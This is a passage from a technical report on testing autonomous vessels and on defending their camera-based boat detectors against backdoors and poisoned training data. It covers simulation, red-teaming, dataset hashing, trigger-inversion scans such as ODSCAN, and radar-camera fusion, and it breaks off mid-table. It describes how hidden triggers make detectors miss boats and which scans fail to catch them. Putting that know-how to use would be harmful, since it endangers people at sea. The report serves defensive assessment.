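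$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\left(d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

If the safe minimum is 100 metres and the vessels pass at 130, the score is 30. If they pass at 80, the score is −20 and the vessel has failed. Because the score measures how close a pass came to failure, a search can use it to move towards scenarios in which the vessel fails.

The search uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the scores of encounters not yet simulated and the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose it predicts 40 metres for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 35. The second has the safer predicted score, but its actual score is more likely to be negative, so it may be the better one to simulate next. The method stops when it finds a failure or has covered the whole range of encounters to the chosen confidence.

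Torben and colleagues used this method to test a small high-speed vessel's collision-avoidance system against requirements for safe distance, COLREG compliance and mission completion. The method covered the range of encounters in a feasible time and found failures that would have been difficult to find by hand or by brute force.

The resulting confidence extends only to the parameters in the search. If the other boat's flag isn't one of them, the search treats two encounters with the same courses and speeds as identical, even if the flags differ. Adding a flag parameter might not help much, because a Gaussian process usually assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, and a backdoor could make the score drop suddenly for only one flag.

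Other search methods are designed to cause a collision. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to steer two other ships into the path of the ship under test. The agent could give each ship up to five new waypoints, and its training penalised abrupt changes of course so that the ships would behave plausibly. The agent caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. An earlier version with one hostile ship had caused only near misses.

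The avoidance system was deliberately simple. It cut the throttle by half, turned a fixed angle to starboard and could respond to only one ship at a time. The team already knew about that last weakness, so the 68% mainly shows that the agent was good at exploiting it and is not a collision rate for ordinary traffic.

Every search of this kind needs a stopping rule. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues point out in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* that trust in the results depends on how many scenarios the testers run and how well these cover the possibilities. Vasanthan and colleagues describe the possibilities as a long tail, in which testers start with situations likely to occur within months and work towards those expected once in 100 years, until the remaining risk is acceptable. That reasoning works for accidents but not for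 sabotage, because an attacker can deliberately create a scene that would otherwise occur once in a century.

### When the simulator already knows where every ship is

A more basic limitation is that many collision-avoidance tests don't run the camera model. In the tests by Sitorus and colleagues, the avoidance system calculates risk from the other ships' positions and velocities. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of how to explain a vessel's manoeuvres to its human supervisors, explicitly assumes perfect knowledge of where the other vessels are. This is a reasonable simplification for studying a planner, but because the detector isn't run, a vessel with a backdoored detector would get the same scores as one with a clean detector.

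Some simulators include imperfect sensors. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, model how rain and fog weaken radar echoes. The typical error in range depends on the radar's bandwidth *B*, the speed of light *c* and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\sigma_R = \frac{c}{2B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

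Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so doubling the range quadruples this error even in clear weather. The simulator adds random errors of the calculated size to each vessel's true position and velocity. These errors average zero, and a tracker can smooth much of them out. A backdoor can produce the same error in frame after frame, which smoothing does not remove.

Testers can imitate that effect without knowing the trigger by tampering with the detector's output inside the simulator. They can delete a boat's bounding box, change its class, move it, or add a box where there is no boat. Patil and colleagues use the 22 Imazu scenarios, a standard set of risky encounters. Combining these scenarios with four kinds of error, five ranges at which the error starts and five durations gives 2,200 runs, which is a modest number for a simulator.

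For each encounter, the runs would show how long a gap in detection the vessel can have without colliding, and whether radar, the tracker or a simulated operator compensates for the missed boat. A developer could then measure several of the conditions for a collision listed earlier. Maritime researchers don't seem to have published such a test for missed and mislabelled vessels. The closest equivalent is the radar simulator from Patil and colleagues.

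Testers should insert the error by deleting a boat's box as it leaves the detector, before any other software uses it. The box should also disappear from the operator's display. On *Solgenia*, where lidar tracking depends on the camera's boxes, deleting the boat only from the planner's camera track would leave its lidar track intact and make the vessel look safer than it is.

Testers can inject errors to measure how likely a collision is if the detector fails in a certain way, but this can't show whether the detector contains a backdoor.

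### Running the real detector

The alternative is to render the scene as images and let the real detector process them. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) did this for cars with Apollo, an open-source driving system. Of 1,200 simulated drives, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. In one, the car turned left and hit a deer that its perception software never detected. In another, it hit a pedestrian half a second after detecting them. Some failures came from poor perception combined with faulty planning code, and testing the two separately might well have missed them.

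A rendered scene could also activate a backdoor if it happened to include the trigger. But rendered triggers may differ from physical ones, as pasted triggers do, so a simulated flag might not activate a backdoor that the model learned from photographs of a real flag. A clean simulator result is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor, even one triggered by a flag the testers thought to include.

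Developers can also test the detector on altered photographs. The benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, from KU Leuven, TU Delft and Columbia University, applies 25 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to three sets of images of ships and waterways. Fifteen of the corruptions come from an existing benchmark for general images. The other ten include rain, drops on the lens, sun glare, objects blocking the view, and combinations such as frost with fog. The team trained each detector five times on clean images and averaged the results.

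The table shows what share of its clean mAP score each detector kept on the largest of the three image sets, averaged over the severity levels.

| Corruption | YOLOv8, smallest | YOLOv8, largest | RT-DETR, largest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Sun glare | 95.5% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Part of the view blocked | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Snow | 59.3% | 74.9% | 58.4% |
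| Changed contrast | 57.0% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Contrast and drops | 40.5% | 52.4% | 67.9% |
| Frost and fog | 41.7% | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| Average of all 25 | 79.1% | 85.4% | 84.6% |

Larger models generally coped better, although all the models in the table scored above 99% on clean images. Combined conditions lowered scores more than their separate effects would predict. If drops and contrast acted independently, the smallest YOLOv8 would keep about 56% of its score (0.983 × 0.570), but it kept only 40.5%. A developer who tests one kind of bad weather at a time could easily overestimate the detector.

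The percentages are relative to each detector's clean score, so a detector can keep a higher percentage on one set of images and still score lower there under corruption. The smallest YOLOv8 kept 74.6% of its clean score on images of Belgian waterways and 71.3% on images from Singapore. Its clean scores were 0.80 and 0.985, so under corruption it scored about 0.60 on the Belgian images and 0.70 on those from Singapore.

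Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish natural corruption from deliberate attacks, and their benchmark covers only natural corruption. Bad weather usually affects the whole image, and detection tends to decline as the weather worsens, so tests at five severity levels give a fair idea of what happens between them. A trigger may occupy a small part of the image and cause a sudden failure, so a backdoored detector could match a clean one on all 25 corruptions.

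The test that blocks part of the view comes closest to simulating a trigger, because it masks a square covering up to half of the ship's bounding box. It would expose a backdoor only if the mask resembled the trigger. The team also merged all the object classes in the Singapore images into one, so a detector that mislabelled a tanker as a buoy would lose no points.

The benchmark does help show which failures are normal. The detectors in the table kept more than 95% of their score in synthetic glare, so glare alone would not easily explain why a vessel repeatedly misses a large ship in sunlight. But real glare off water may be harsher, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues call for more images with natural corruption.

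### Trials at sea

A sea trial tests the actual camera in real light and on a moving deck, but it can't provide enough encounters for a tight bound on the collision rate. A team that stages 20 encounters a day would need 500 days to reach 10,000. Sixty encounters without a collision would lower the upper bound only to 4.9%. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* concludes that real-life testing alone can't support safe deployment and that large-scale simulation has to supplement it.

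Sea trials are better used to check the simulator's assumptions. A team could measure how far away the detector first picks up a small boat, how quickly the vessel turns in waves, and how long an operator takes to respond. It could also repeat a few injected failures on the water by suppressing the detector's bounding boxes while a person stands ready to take control. If the vessel stops later than it did in the simulator, the team should correct the simulator and rerun the tests.

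Testers could vary the flags and covers on the target boat with little extra work. There are far too many possible triggers to test them all this way, but common local flags and hull markings are the ones most likely to set off a backdoor by accident.

### What a red team can find

A red team plays the attacker, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. RED-AI, the framework Walter and colleagues used before and during the Plymouth flag trial, has five stages:

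1. Scope: the team and the owner agree on what to test, what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong and how to disclose vulnerabilities.
2. Information gathering and threat modelling: the team finds out who trained the model, when, on what data and with which reused software, then works out where an attacker might get in.
3. Evaluation: the team tries relevant attacks, with or without access to the model's internals, and ranks them by likelihood, ease and gain to the attacker.
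4. Reporting and mitigation: the owner gets the findings, recommended defences and a list of what the team could not test.
5. Validation and retesting: the team checks the fixes and repeats the evaluation as new attacks appear.

For a backdoor, the second stage may be more useful than the attacks. On Bauza, the team found that the station had no specific entry for the camera module in its software records and no apparent policy on attacks against AI. Without a record of the module, an operator could struggle to work out which vessels need a clean model after someone finds a backdoor. The team recommended hashing the training data to reveal later changes, and restricting and logging access to it.

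The published account leaves out the last two stages for Bauza to avoid repetition, so it doesn't show whether any fixes worked.

A red team that plants its own backdoor already knows the trigger. Its success shows that the developer's defences can fail, but doesn't reveal whether the model already contained someone else's backdoor. Walter and colleagues add that an attacker who can reach the training data may also be able to alter the validation and test data. Keeping the test images with a separate custodian would help prevent that, but even untampered images would not reveal the backdoor.

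A blind exercise would be more informative. If the red team gave the developer's reviewers 20 models, ten of them backdoored, and the reviewers caught eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%. That range is wide but better than a guess, and it would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the red team had thought of.

### Deciding which failures matter

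Hazard analysis helps a team choose which failures to inject and which defences to rely on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as controllers and feedback, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

A control action can be unsafe in several ways. Take a turn to starboard:

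| Unsafe control action | How a backdoor could cause it |
|---|---|
| The USV doesn't turn | The detector never reports the boat |
| It turns too late | The boat reappears at short range |
| It stops turning too soon | The track disappears and the planner returns to its route |
| It turns when it shouldn't | The detector reports a boat that isn't there |

Each row suggests a set of simulator runs. STPA doesn't require analysts to know the trigger or how likely an attack is, because glare, a broken camera link and a backdoor can all leave the planner with the same false picture. But if analysts treat the detector as a component that only fails at random, they may overlook a failure that happens on every vessel in the fleet at once.

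The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency, is specific to autonomous ships. Analysts describe which functions are automated and who supervises them, identify what could go wrong, and then assess the severity of the outcome and the strength of the safeguards. They don't need to know how often the software fails, which helps because nobody has that figure for backdoors. The most likely mistake is to count the same safeguard twice. For example, an analyst might treat Bauza's operator overlay and its module for lost connections as separate safeguards, although they share a detector.

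Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a University of York method, helps developers build a safety case for a trained model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer their benchmark as evidence for the verification stage. Poisoning would enter mainly during data management or model learning, so good verification results can't make up for missing records from those stages.

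The model's safety case then has to fit into the safety case for the whole vessel. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) uses contracts between components for this, with simulation tests as part of the evidence that each component meets its contract. A planner's contract might require it to keep a safe distance from every vessel that the perception system reports. If a backdoor makes the perception system miss a boat, the planner can meet this contract and the ferry can still hit the boat.

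### A sample safety claim

A developer could try to claim that the detector has no backdoor, but behavioural tests can't establish that, and searches of the model, such as trigger inversion, can miss one. It is more practical to assume that the backdoor exists:

> In daylight, in coastal waters and at closing speeds of up to 20 knots, a backdoor that hides another boat from the USV's camera model will not cause the USV to hit that boat.

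The opening conditions are part of the vessel's operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is designed to work. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracking doesn't depend on the camera model | Design review, and simulator runs with the camera's boxes deleted | Shared software that the review overlooked |
| Radar tracks every boat before the USV has to turn | Sea trials with small boats in waves | Boats that return little radar energy |
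| The planner avoids a boat that only radar has found | The injected-error runs, scored for distance and COLREG compliance | Encounters missing from the simulator |
| The USV can turn or stop in time | Manoeuvring trials in wind and current | A heavier load or a narrow channel |

The second step is the weakest. In the head-on encounter at 20 knots, the USV has to begin its turn at about 400 metres. If the radar scans every 2.5 seconds and needs five echoes in ten scans to confirm a track, confirmation takes 10 to 22.5 seconds, during which the gap closes by roughly 100 to 230 metres. The other boat must therefore start returning echoes at 500 to 630 metres. A low fibreglass hull like that of the USV in the Lake Erie collision may not return echoes at that range.

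Fifty-nine approaches without a late or missing track would show, with 95% confidence, that radar fails in fewer than 5% of cases. This failure rate is an average over the boats in the trial. An attacker who understands the system would choose a kayak or an inflatable, for which the rate could be much higher. The developer could restrict the claim to boats with radar reflectors, but the USV has no control over which boats it meets. Slowing down in waters with many small craft would help more, because it would give the radar more time to detect them.

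Vasanthan and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how a software update will change a complex system's behaviour, so test results can quickly go out of date. Updates affect this claim less than most because the argument for it is already based on the assumption that the camera model fails. Replacing that model would not affect the four steps as long as the rest of the software stays the same, but changing the radar tracker or the planner would mean running the tests again.

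## Checking training data and searching models for hidden triggers

Even if a vessel can cope with a faulty camera model, its developer should try to keep backdoors out of the model. Before installation, the developer can check the training data or search the finished model for hidden triggers. Data checks take little effort and stop some attackers outright, but they depend on records that someone must start keeping early. Searching the model requires fewer records but is much less reliable.

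### What a hash proves

Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its cryptographic hash. A developer who hashes a folder of labelled boat photographs in April and gets the same result in June therefore knows that the folder has not changed. But if an attacker tampered with the labels in March, the hashes will still match, because the dataset was already poisoned when the developer first hashed it.

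The most detailed government guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes one attack that hashes do stop. Some very large image datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images hosted there. NSA estimates that gaining enough control to poison such a dataset costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. If the curator publishes a hash of each original image, downloaders can discard any that no longer match. A vessel developer that never uses such a dataset directly may still start from weights pretrained on one.

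Hashes don't help with images newly scraped from the web, as some of Bauza's were, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with. The NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. For a vessel developer, that test would probably rule out most photographs of any particular harbour.

An attacker who can change both the images and the list of hashes can replace the original hashes with hashes of the altered images. NSA therefore recommends digital signatures and an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the database. An insider could still sign a poisoned revision, but the ledger would show who signed it.

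### Labels, inspection and a bill of materials

Someone still has to judge whether the images were sound when the developer hashed them. If 3% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 95% chance of containing at least one tampered image:

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

A reviewer will probably see a tampered image but may not recognise it, because a boat without a box around it looks like a labeller's oversight. It would help to have a second person label the sample from scratch, and then to look for a pattern where the two sets of labels disagree, such as the same flag on most of the unlabelled boats. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, though, a sample of 100 images has only about a 10% chance of including a tampered one.

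The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats labelling as a primary route for attacks because a malicious labeller can plant a backdoor without altering the images. Using trusted labellers reduces that risk, but not the risk of clean-label attacks such as Lee and Lee's. The NSA says subtle edits are harder to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers.

NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but this can take a lot of data. In the clothing-based attack described earlier, reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% lowered the attack's success rate only from 85% to 58%. A developer would need five times as many images to lower the poisoning rate that much by adding clean data.

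When a supplier releases a new version of a dataset, a hash shows only that something has changed. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) produces compact fingerprints that estimate how much two datasets overlap. In a test on images of handwritten digits, it estimated a similarity of 52.5% between a full training set and half of that set, where the true value was 50%. An unexpectedly large difference between versions would be a reason to inspect the new images, though the fingerprints can't show whether those images are malicious.

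A bill of materials lists a product's components and where they came from. For a vessel's detector, it would cover the pretrained weights, the images and labels, any cloud service that ran the training, and the software versions. If someone found a backdoor, the list would show which vessels need a new model, though it would not reveal the backdoor itself. *AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026) proposes combining such a record with signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

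The equivalent from ETSI, the European standards body, is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its 13 principles include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, and testing. NSA goes further on suppliers and advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly sign one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

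### How trigger inversion works

If the records are missing, the developer has to examine the model itself. In trigger inversion, the tester searches by optimisation for a pattern that makes the model misbehave consistently. With an image classifier, which gives one label to the whole picture, the tester pastes a trial pattern *p* onto a clean image *x* through a mask *m* that sets how strongly each pixel of the pattern shows:

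$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

The model's weights stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise

$$\ell\big(M(x'),\,y_t\big) + \sum m$$

The first term is small when the model *M* assigns the altered image to the target class *y*<sub>t</sub>, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The tester repeats this for each class. It usually takes a large pattern to make a clean model classify every image as a buoy, but a small one may be enough for a backdoored model because it has learned a shortcut to that class.

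With a detector, the tester doesn't know which object the trigger affects, where the trigger has to be, or where the false box will appear. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, who presented the *ODSCAN* method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, calculate that *N* classes and *B* possible boxes in the picture give *N* × *B* × *B* combinations of target class, trigger position and resulting box. An image of only 300 by 300 pixels has about 2 billion possible boxes.

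The detector's last steps also make the search harder. They delete boxes with low confidence and then remove duplicates, so a small improvement in the trial pattern may not change the output at all. The optimiser then has no information about how to adjust the pattern. Scanners built for classifiers took 50 hours on average to check one detector.

ODSCAN reduces the search in several steps:

1. It pastes random patches on and near objects and notes which wrong classes gain the most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of true and false class. "Background" counts as a class, so a boat that disappears is a boat that has turned into background.
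2. It tries trigger positions only on or near the affected object.
3. It works with the detector's raw candidate boxes, before any deletions. One common detector, SSD, has 8,732 of these for a small image and keeps about eight on average.
4. It first optimises the pattern for all relevant candidate boxes, then concentrates on those that have begun to respond.
5. It restricts the pattern to a polygon, such as a triangle or rectangle, because some backdoors respond only to a precise shape.
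6. It reports a backdoor if the recovered pattern works on at least 60% of images and produces the false class with a confidence of at least 0.8.

For a visible object, the quantity that ODSCAN minimises in the fourth step is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,w_i\,\ell(l_i, y_t)$$

Here *l*<sub>i</sub> is the set of class scores for candidate box *i*. The sign *s*<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the box closely overlaps the object and −1 if it doesn't, so the optimiser pushes overlapping boxes towards the false class and the others away from it. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is 1 at first, and later equals the model's confidence that the box belongs to the false class.

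The last step tests confidence because an adversarial patch can fool a clean detector more than half the time. When it does, the detector's confidence is usually lower than a real trigger produces in a backdoored detector.

### How well ODSCAN finds backdoors

Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on models from TrojAI, the US government research programme on hidden backdoors. ODSCAN caught 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones, according to counts calculated from their percentages. A scan took about seven minutes on average in one TrojAI round. It requires the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class.

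If backdoors are rare, a false-alarm rate of 6% means that most alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vessel detectors have a backdoor. ODSCAN would flag about 95 of them, along with about 580 clean models, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A clean result would be more informative, since only about one in 2,000 of the models that passed would have a backdoor. Both ratios assume that the triggers resemble those in the tests.

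Two years later, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* independently tested ODSCAN on 216 models with backdoors that affect the whole scene, and ODSCAN detected none of them. The backdoors came from three attacks, including BadDet's relabelling of every object in the picture, which Cheng and colleagues had detected in 29 of 30 models.

The triggers probably explain much of the difference. The later team varied the triggers' pattern, size and position, and reports that ODSCAN could not recover patterns such as a chessboard. Cheng and colleagues had recovered some complicated triggers, including a traffic sign, but in that test they told the search which false class the trigger produced. The later team was also promoting a rival method, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger is in much the same position as that team and shouldn't rely on the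 95% figure.

ODSCAN searches for triggers using polygons, but it can also detect some backdoors triggered by ordinary objects. Cheng and colleagues trained 40 detectors to misbehave when two particular kinds of object appeared together, and ODSCAN caught 39. They explain that a patch resembling one of the objects was enough to set off the backdoor. That might not work for the person under an umbrella in *CIS-BA*, where the arrangement matters, or for the overlapping boxes in *Phantom*. It also might not work for the mug that Liu and colleagues used in *DETOUR*, because the model learned the mug from many angles and a polygon imitates only one. ODSCAN has not been tested on any of these triggers. It could also miss a trigger on a buoy that makes the detector overlook a boat well to the buoy's side, since it searches only near the boat.

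### Looking for a shift in the classes

The rival method, DistScan, detects backdoors from a side effect of poisoning, without trying to recover a trigger. If 70% of the labelled objects in the training data are boats, 20% are ships and 10% are buoys, a clean detector's raw predictions should follow roughly the same proportions. Poisoning can shift the predicted proportions, even on images without the trigger.

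DistScan collects the raw predictions for some clean images, before the detector removes duplicates, and works out the share in each class, *P*. It compares these with the shares in the training data, *R*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q), \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+R)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *D* is zero when the shares match, and DistScan flags the model if *D* exceeds a threshold.

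The same study tested MIA, which checks for disagreement between the two stages of a two-stage detector and so can't be used on a one-stage model such as Bauza's YOLOv8.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN, original tests | Weights and about 20 clean images per class | 123 of 129 | 8 of 136 |
| ODSCAN, whole-scene attacks | The same | 0 of 216 | None |
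| DistScan, whole-scene attacks | Raw predictions, training class counts and clean images | 204 of 216 | 1 of 18 in one setting, none in the other eleven |
| MIA, whole-scene attacks | Outputs of both stages of a two-stage detector | 55 of 108 | 0–67%, depending on the setting |

DistScan's figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. For each method, the team chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models it was scoring, which a developer with one suspect model can't do. The team also kept only backdoors that made detection fail almost completely when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides one boat beside one flag would probably shift the class shares less.

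In further tests that included attacks on individual objects, DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Some vessel detectors have only one class, so every prediction belongs to it, *D* is always zero, and DistScan can't detect a backdoor. If a detector has several classes, clean images from a marina full of buoys could shift the class shares and cause a false alarm. The developer also needs true class counts, which a malicious supplier could adjust to match the model's predictions.

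### Weight analysis and Detector Cleanse

Weight analysis requires no test images. Researchers train many clean and backdoored models, then train a second program to classify them by their weights. The trained program is fast, but the reference models have to resemble the suspect one. In TrojAI's second round on object detectors, teams had 185 reference models covering four kinds of backdoor, and the best weight analysis reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.69. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the detectors, whose 35 to 44 million weights made a backdoor harder to find. A vessel developer would probably have to train dozens of maritime detectors, half of them backdoored, to try the method.

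Detector Cleanse, a defence proposed in *BadDet*, checks images rather than the model. It blends pieces of clean images into each box the detector reports and measures how uncertain the class becomes. An ordinary boat's label should become less certain, while a trigger may keep forcing the same label. Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods are of limited use for inspecting a model in advance, because the defender rarely has triggered images. Detector Cleanse also cannot test for boats the detector has missed, because they have no boxes. It is therefore better suited to catching false labels and nonexistent boats during a voyage than to approving a model ashore.

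### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean images may not remove a detector's backdoor. A backdoored detector already handles most clean images well, so training on them creates little pressure to change the weights that respond to the trigger. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect of other changes.

TrojAI's fidelity score is a useful way to judge the result. It multiplies the fraction of the attack that a repair removes by the fraction of clean accuracy that survives:

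$$F = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

The T-shirt attack's success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 78.5% after retraining, which would score only 0.21 out of 1 even with no loss of clean accuracy (ACC). Fine-tuning on clean images therefore does not always remove a backdoor.

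Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to matter little on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor is there. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives results for a simple form of pruning on street-sign classifiers. After pruning, the triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71% for the backdoored models but only 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. A developer who prunes every model as a precaution could therefore make a vessel's look-out worse.

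More drastic retraining looks more promising. One TrojAI team developed SEAM, which trains the model on randomly labelled images to erase both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with correct labels. Another method, ETF-FT, overwrites the network's last layer and retrains the rest. Both scored well for fidelity, but the programme's repair tests covered classifiers and language models, not object detectors.

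Knowing the trigger also helps developers repair a model. With language models, a TrojAI team used recovered triggers to reduce attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. A vessel developer who recovered a flag pattern could similarly add correctly labelled pictures of boats flying it to the training data. This would leave any second backdoor in place, and the developer could confirm the repair only for the known trigger.

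The safest remedy is to discard the weights and train again from trusted weights and data. The developer would again need the provenance records to choose them, because retraining on the same poisoned images would probably recreate the backdoor.

### What TrojAI concluded

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and focused on checking models after training. It didn't cover finding poisoned examples in a dataset, so its results don't show how well data controls work.

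The programme found trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. Its best ROC-AUC scores in the two object-detection rounds were 0.96 and 0.93. But it takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same false class, or when the trigger looks like a normal part of the data, as an ordinary flag or hull cover would.

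Backdoor detectors also tended to overfit to the conditions of a particular round. Many still worked when the model architecture changed but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Combining methods from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a developer with the time should run more than one kind of scan. However, running several scans would produce more false alarms if one alarm were enough to reject a model.

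Some of those alarms would come from what the programme calls natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts like the striped boat cover in the earlier example. A security investigator would count these as false alarms, but the developer should still fix the model because the vessel could hit a boat with such a cover.

The final report treats the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may remain partly vulnerable. It recommends combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filtering and continuous monitoring.

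### Scanning a vessel's detector

No published study appears to have tested any of these model scans on a maritime detector. ODSCAN's trials used everyday photographs, synthetic scenes and aerial images, and DistScan's used everyday photographs. Walter and colleagues at Plymouth trained a network to find tampered images in a dataset, but did not report searching a finished model for an unknown trigger.

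Distance could be a serious problem for ODSCAN. It usually looks for a pattern 5–10% as wide as the image, or 96 to 192 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, a flag 1 metre wide appears that large only at about 5 to 10 metres. ODSCAN might still find a backdoor that responds to the flag at that range, but it could miss one that the attacker trained only on distant boats. The developer could search for much smaller patterns, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

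A useful trial would train 60 vessel detectors, half of them with backdoors, and give them to testers who don't know which are which. The triggers should include flags at several distances, ordinary objects and arrangements of two boats. If a scan caught all 30 backdoored models, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would start at about 88%. The clean models are just as important because they would show how often the scan raises false alarms. A developer couldn't use a scan that flagged every detector trained on images of a crowded marina.

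## Monitoring and cross-checking sensors during a voyage

Since a scan can miss a backdoor, a vessel may put to sea with one in its camera model. It can still avoid a collision if another sensor detects the boat that the camera model misses. Radar is the obvious candidate, because a flag that triggers the backdoor doesn't change the boat's radar echo. How much radar helps depends on what the software does when radar detects a boat and the camera model doesn't.

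### When radar and camera disagree

Suppose the camera model normally detects 90% of nearby boats, radar detects 70%, and their misses are independent. A trigger then makes the camera model miss every boat.

| Rule for accepting a contact | Boats missed, no trigger | Boats missed, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 100% |
| Radar alone | 30% | 30% |
| Either sensor | 3% | 30% |
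| Both sensors | 37% | 100% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false contacts, because a wave that returns a radar echo seldom coincides with a patch of glare that looks like a boat. But under this rule, a trigger that stops the camera model from detecting boats makes the vessel miss every boat, even those the radar detects. The 3% figure for the either-sensor rule is probably optimistic, because a low grey inflatable is hard for both sensors to detect.

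As a compromise, a presence check raises an alarm when radar tracks an object that the camera has not detected, so the vessel can respond cautiously without treating every echo as a confirmed boat. In this example it would catch 70% of the hidden boats. It would also raise alarms for the camera model's ordinary misses, about three a day for a vessel that passes 40 boats daily (40 × 0.7 × 0.1), and for rocks, wave echoes and anything else the detector has no class for. The check has to wait until an object is close enough for the camera to detect it, or every distant boat would set it off.

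The software must also work out which echo belongs to which bounding box. At the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a radar bearing resolution of half to one degree corresponds to 9 to 17 pixels. If a yacht lies that close to a hidden motorboat in the image, the software might match the motorboat's echo to the yacht's box and raise no alarm. Allowing only one radar track per box would help, provided the radar tracks the two boats separately.

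### The Plymouth fusion defence

The Plymouth researchers who ran the 2023 flag trial later built Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), a defence that compares sensors. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* describes it. Their data consists of 4K camera footage and screen recordings of the radar, navigational charts and AIS from Bauza, which they operated off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024.

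Three separately fine-tuned YOLOv8 models look for contacts in the camera, radar and AIS images. DFCR then makes three checks:

- Whether other sensors report the same contact.
- Whether the positions agree, using a matrix that converts a point on the radar display into a point in the camera image.
- Whether details such as size agree. An AIS message from an oil tanker should not match the small echo of a buoy.

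Each check adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence score if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails:

$$C_{\text{final}} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k\right)\right)$$

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is the model's original confidence, *δ*<sub>k</sub> is the size of the adjustment, and *s*<sub>k</sub> is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. DFCR shows the final score to the remote operator but doesn't block a contact or steer the vessel.

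The team scored the results by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the system's confidence that a contact is real and the true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for an invented one. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Test | Ordinary models | DFCR | Best conventional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
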